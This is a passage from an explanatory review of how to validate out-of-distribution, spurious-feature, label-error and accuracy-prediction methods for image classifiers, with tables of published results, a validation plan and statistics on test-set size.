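| ResNet-50 | 59.4 | 64.1 | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Vision transformer | 24.2 | 33.5 | 69.0 | 78.3 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 17.0 | 25.7 | 67.8 | 77.3 |
| EVA-02 | 16.9 | 18.8 | 65.0 | 70.5 |
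| DINOv3 | 18.1 | 38.4 | 64.4 | 80.2 |

Going from ResNet-50 to EVA-02 lowers the FPR@95 by more than 42 points on NINCO but by only 15 points on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Detectors that look nearly adequate on NINCO still accept about two thirds of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images as in-distribution.

Image–text models did better when they were given names for things outside ImageNet. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class and flagged images that matched those names better than the ImageNet names. With this method, the best model, SigLIP2, had an FPR@95 of 51.3%. The rate fell to 6.0% when the model was given the correct names of all 522 things. No real detector would have that list, but the result suggests that the model can distinguish the images and mainly lacks the right names to compare them with.

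Fi-ImageNet-1k has only 655 images, too few to measure small differences reliably. At that size, an FPR@95 of 65% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points. That is much smaller than the 48-point gap between EVA-02's results on NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k. But the 0.6-point difference between EVA-02 and DINOv3 is too small to be meaningful, and many detectors also differ by only a few points. Choosing the best of 21 detectors on the same images also makes the reported values slightly too low.

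More importantly, each image is in the set because people mistook it for an ImageNet class, so the set contains look-alikes and almost no obviously foreign objects. An FPR@95 of 65% therefore measures performance on confusing cases, not how often a detector would miss an unknown object in use. Networks trained on ImageNet also seem to learn some of its labelling errors, so a detector may accept the Denison barb because the picture does resemble training pictures labelled "electric ray". Other teams cannot yet examine the images, which Rozumnyi and colleagues plan to release once the paper is accepted.

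## Which datasets should a new detection or evaluation method be tested on?

A new method should be tested on a dataset where the correct answer to the question it addresses is already known. The class labels in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mostly record what is in each picture. They do not show which features a network relies on, which labels are wrong, or how accurate a network will be on other images. To test a method for finding any of these, researchers need another source for the answer, such as a cue they planted in the images or a second set of labels. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are good datasets to build such tests from, but success on these two alone is weak evidence that a method works elsewhere.

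### Planted cues for detectors of spurious features

Nobody has a full list of the spurious features that networks learn from ImageNet. People can check a detector's report that a network relies on bird feeders, but if the detector reports nothing, they cannot tell whether it missed something. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore planted cues themselves, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag or a striped pattern to the training images of one class, or blurred the background in those images.

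A planted cue is useful only if the network learns to rely on it. To check this, they took images without the cue that the network had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and calculated

spurious score = share of these images that the network now assigns to the cue's class

A network counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. The normal networks show how often a detector raises a false alarm.

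Some of the tested methods, called feature attribution methods, highlight the pixels that most influenced a prediction. The table shows how closely these pixels matched the planted tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

| Attribution method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
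| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the methods highlighted the tag almost as strongly for normal networks, which ignored it, as for networks that relied on it. Without the normal networks for comparison, the results would have looked like a success. The methods also did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

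Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had not been warned about possible spurious cues did not clearly reject the networks that relied on them, whichever type of explanation they saw. Among those who had been warned, only the participants using concept activation rejected these networks. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods when the cue is unknown and concludes that some may be effective, so the negative result may depend partly on how the methods are scored.

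Researchers can also vary how useful the cue is. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of each class's training images, in steps of 10%, and trained a classifier at each level. The method's output correlated with the classifiers' growing reliance on the block (0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets). This is a useful check, but almost any measure that changes steadily across the eleven classifiers would also correlate well.

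False-alarm rates are hard to measure with few clean inputs. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tested a detector on classifiers that combine images and text. The detector flagged every planted image cue and 73.8% of the planted text cues, with no false alarms. But the test pools had only 10 to 15 inputs per group. Even with 30 clean inputs, a detector that wrongly flags 10% of them on average would have about a 4% chance of raising no false alarms.

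Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, faced a similar problem with methods that look for groups of images on which a network does badly. Nobody can calculate the share of false discoveries without knowing all of the network's real weaknesses, so they generated pictures of simple shapes and gave wrong training labels to chosen groups, such as all pictures with both a square and a circle. The resulting networks were about 99% accurate outside these groups and almost always wrong inside them. The team then ran partly controlled experiments on 100,000 ordinary photographs and found the same trends.

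The follow-up on photographs matters because planted cues are usually simpler than natural ones. A detector that misses a hospital tag will probably miss subtler cues too, but finding the tag doesn't guarantee that it will find a bird feeder. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) reports a similar problem with tools that detect whether a language model was trained on a benchmark. Earlier researchers had tested these tools almost entirely under controlled conditions. Under more realistic conditions, the tools gave the right answer in only 201 of 335 tests.

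### Human mistakes for detectors of label errors

The easiest way to test a label-error detector is to change some labels at random and see whether the detector finds them. But random changes often produce obvious errors, such as a frog labelled "truck", while people labelling images tend to confuse things that look alike.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected real mistakes by having three Mechanical Turk workers label each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They did not use the official labels to reject bad work. Their dataset, CIFAR-10N, has several sets of labels. Individual workers' labels are wrong for about 18% of images, and the majority vote is wrong for 9%. A "worst" set, which uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, is wrong for 40%.

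They divided the images in each class into five groups of similar pictures to test whether the mistakes depended on the picture as well as the class. Workers made different mistakes in different groups. Artificial errors that confused each pair of classes at the same rate as the workers did were similar across groups. The difference was far too large to be due to chance.

Human labeling mistakes also harmed training more than artificial ones did. An ordinary network was 4.4 points less accurate when trained on the majority-vote labels than when trained on labels with matching artificial errors, and the gap was 9 points for the "worst" labels. Some training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels had almost no gap, so the choice between human and artificial errors can change which method looks best.

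The same is true of detectors. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023) tested five detectors on random errors and on mistakes by individual workers. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of wrong labels found with the share of flagged labels that are wrong (1 is perfect).

| Detector | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, human | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, human |
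|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMD | 0.971 | 0.866 | 0.898 | 0.739 |
| TracIn | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.774 |
| SimiFeat | 0.968 | 0.884 | 0.881 | 0.770 |
| CLIP without training | 0.956 | 0.770 | 0.883 | 0.779 |
| Confident learning | 0.765 | 0.881 | 0.732 | 0.744 |

The team's own method, SEMD, ranked first on CIFAR-10 when the label errors were random, but fourth when they were human. It ranked last on CIFAR-100 with human errors, where the best detector flagged any image whose label differed from CLIP's prediction.

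Part of the change in ranking could come from the number of errors, since 60% of the labels were wrong in the random tests but only 17% and 40% in the human ones. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) helps to separate the effect of the error rate from that of the type of error. In its tests, each detector flagged as many images as there were wrong labels, and its score was the share of wrong labels it missed. With random errors on CIFAR-10, the best of 25 detectors missed 7.1% when 20% of the labels were wrong and 5.6% when 50% were. On CIFAR-10N's "worst" labels, where the error rate is between those two, the best detector missed 12.6%. Human mistakes therefore seem harder to find even at a similar error rate.

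Similarly, in text classification, *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that two common kinds of artificial label error do not resemble real annotators' mistakes, which are harder to distinguish from correct labels.

CIFAR-10N's label errors are more realistic than random ones, but they are not typical. Its workers were paid by the task and made many more mistakes than CIFAR-10's original labellers, and no ordinary labelling project would produce the "worst" set. ImageNet's own errors may be a better test for a detector meant to clean up ImageNet-like data. ReImageNet and ReaL both provide reference labels, but they often disagree about which official labels are wrong, so reporting results under both would be sensible.

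### Many kinds of shift for predictors of accuracy

Methods that predict a classifier's accuracy without labels are easy to check by labelling the new images. But the results depend heavily on which images are used. The ten methods in ODP-Bench mostly worked on artificial damage and generally failed on natural shifts. For each dataset, Yu and colleagues measured how well the ranking of classifiers by predicted accuracy matched their ranking by true accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and a negative correlation means the method tends to rank worse classifiers higher.

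The table shows four of the ten methods. ATC counts the images on which a classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold, and Agreement measures how often classifiers give the same answer. COTT compares the predicted classes with the mix of classes in the original validation data, and Dispersion measures how far apart the predicted classes are in a network's features. The last column shows how many of all ten methods had a correlation above 0.7.

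| Test images | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Dispersion | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificial damage) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Chest X-rays, one patient group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 0.78 | 1 |

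COTT looks nearly perfect when tested only on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-V2, but it ranked classifiers in almost the reverse order on waterbirds photographed against land. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may be the cause. For example, classifiers that have learned to associate blond hair with women are confidently wrong about blond men, so methods that rely on confidence give misleading results.

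Not every natural shift is this difficult. On NICO++, which varies the backgrounds of photographs, nine of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7. The results for waterbirds and X-rays are rough, because each comes from only 30 classifiers, many of which differ only in their random starting point. But the failures are so large that a new method needs testing on spurious correlations as well as on blur and noise.

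### What CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are still good for

CIFAR-10 images are small enough for computationally heavy experiments that would be impossible on larger images, such as Carter and colleagues' search through single pixels. Wei and colleagues say that small images make comparisons fairer because the results depend less on who has the most computing power. Many trained networks are also available, especially for ImageNet. Yu and colleagues could download 109 ImageNet networks for ODP-Bench but had to train their own for most of the other datasets.

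Corrected labels have made ImageNet and CIFAR-10 more useful. ImageNet has ReImageNet, by Volkov and colleagues, and CIFAR-10 has CIFAR-10H for its test images and CIFAR-10N for its training images. Few other datasets have been checked as thoroughly.

The main argument against relying on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet alone is that both consist of photographs from the web, and many networks have already seen them or similar ones. Krumpl and colleagues also point out that neither was designed for OOD detection, and that test sets of supposedly unknown objects often contain known ones. Their alternative, ICONIC-444, has 3.1 million images of objects such as grains, nuts and glass falling through an industrial sorting machine. Only one class went through the machine at a time, so the labels do not depend on someone recognising a type of wheat in a picture.

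A dataset derived from ImageNet can also be a poor test even if its topic seems right. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examined benchmarks for methods that reduce networks' reliance on spurious features and proposed three requirements: ordinary training should do worse on some groups of images than others, different methods should get different scores, and similar benchmarks should rank methods similarly.

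ImageNetBG, which uses Xiao and colleagues' nine broad ImageNet classes, failed all three. An ordinary network's accuracy varied little across the dataset's groups, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds, a set of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. Benchmarks that do distinguish between methods can still rank them differently. For example, the best method on Waterbirds was second-worst on NICO++.

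Bell and colleagues recommend choosing the benchmark that is most similar to the intended use. They measure similarity by how much the spurious feature adds to the difficulty of the task:

K = log( P(correct labels | reweighted network) / P(correct labels | ordinary network) )

Both probabilities are for the worst-performing group. The reweighted network is trained with more weight on small groups, so it gains less from the spurious feature. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds, −0.01 for ImageNetBG and −0.47 for NICO++, which suggests that spurious features matter much more on Waterbirds than on the other two datasets. Calculating K requires labels for the suspected feature, so K cannot be used for a feature nobody has thought of.

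### A validation plan

No single source recommends all of the following steps, and some are inferences from the evidence.

1. Develop the method on data reserved for that purpose. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet training images are a good choice. Pickler and colleagues propose choosing a detector's settings on a small subset with known answers and scoring it on the rest. *LEMoN* (2024), a label-error detector, similarly uses separate data for tuning and testing on several datasets.
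2. Score the finished method once on a sealed test set. Recht and colleagues recommend that dataset creators keep some images hidden, but using them only once is an inference. It may be stricter than necessary for test sets as large as CIFAR-10's, but Fregonara and colleagues found more inflation on small ones, and test sets for detectors are often small.
3. Repeat the test on a dataset from another source. Krumpl and colleagues call for a suite of clean benchmarks from distinct domains. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 are useful extra checks, but their pictures come from much the same sources as the originals.
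4. Plant a cue, and include networks or images without it as a control. Adebayo and colleagues use this procedure for explanation methods. Extending it to other detectors is an inference. For example, to test an OOD detector, a researcher could give known images the colours or compression of the unknown ones and check that the detector still accepts them.
5. Compare the method with a trivial baseline. Pickler and colleagues criticise earlier studies for testing new detectors against only one or two alternatives. Including a trivial one is an inference from cases where it won, such as CLIP's first place on CIFAR-100's human errors.
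6. Check a sample of labels by hand. Guo recommends reporting accuracy on corrected labels next to the original figure. The hand check is an inference for datasets that have no corrected labels. It should include random images as well as those where the method and the label disagree, because correcting only the disagreements favours the method. If 20 of 200 random images have wrong labels, the error rate is 10%, give or take about 4 points.

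Researchers should choose the baselines before they see any results on the held-out test set, so that they cannot pick ones that happened to do badly. In the study of hard test sets, Guo fitted a curve that predicts the share of wrong labels from the share of images that pass a screen. Guo fixed the predictors and baselines before reading any held-out results, and marked the analyses that were added later.

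Guo's results also support using a second source and a baseline. The curve's predictions were off by an average of 2.4 points for new types of classifier on the same ImageNet images, but by about 10 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-V2. When Guo applied the screening rule used for ImageNet-A, the curve was off by 30.5 points, while a trivial baseline was off by 17.5.

In one experiment by Zarzecki and colleagues, a tool called CoDeC classified the data as part of the language model's training data in all 32 cases. It was right in 16 of them, which is no better than random guessing.

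### How many test images are enough to compare two detectors?

Test sets with carefully checked answers tend to be small. Fi-ImageNet-1k has 655 images, and ODP-Bench's waterbird and X-ray sets have 642 and 661. Suppose detector A wrongly accepts 49% of 655 unknown images and detector B wrongly accepts 51%. Each rate has a 95% margin of error of about 3.8 percentage points. A's lead of 2 points, or 13 images, is about half that margin.

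A paired test can be more sensitive because both detectors judged the same images. It uses only the images on which they disagree. If there are m of these and chance alone decides which detector is right on each, the standard deviation of the lead is √m images. A lead of 13 images is therefore 13/√m standard deviations, which must be at least about 1.96 for the lead to be significant at the usual 5% level.

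| Images on which A and B disagree | A right | B right | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 (20%) | 72 | 59 | 1.1 |
| 33 (5%) | 23 | 10 | 2.3 |

In the first case, chance would produce a lead this large about a quarter of the time, while in the second the lead is probably real. The boundary is at about 44 images on which the detectors disagree, or 7% of the test set. Two versions of the same detector might disagree that rarely, but detectors that work on different principles would probably disagree more often.

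If two detectors disagree on 20% of images, a test set needs about 3,900 images to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference between them. This assumes that the researcher chose the two detectors before seeing their scores, rather than picking the best of 21 afterwards. A table of percentages does not show how often two detectors disagree, so other researchers need published results for each image to run the paired test.
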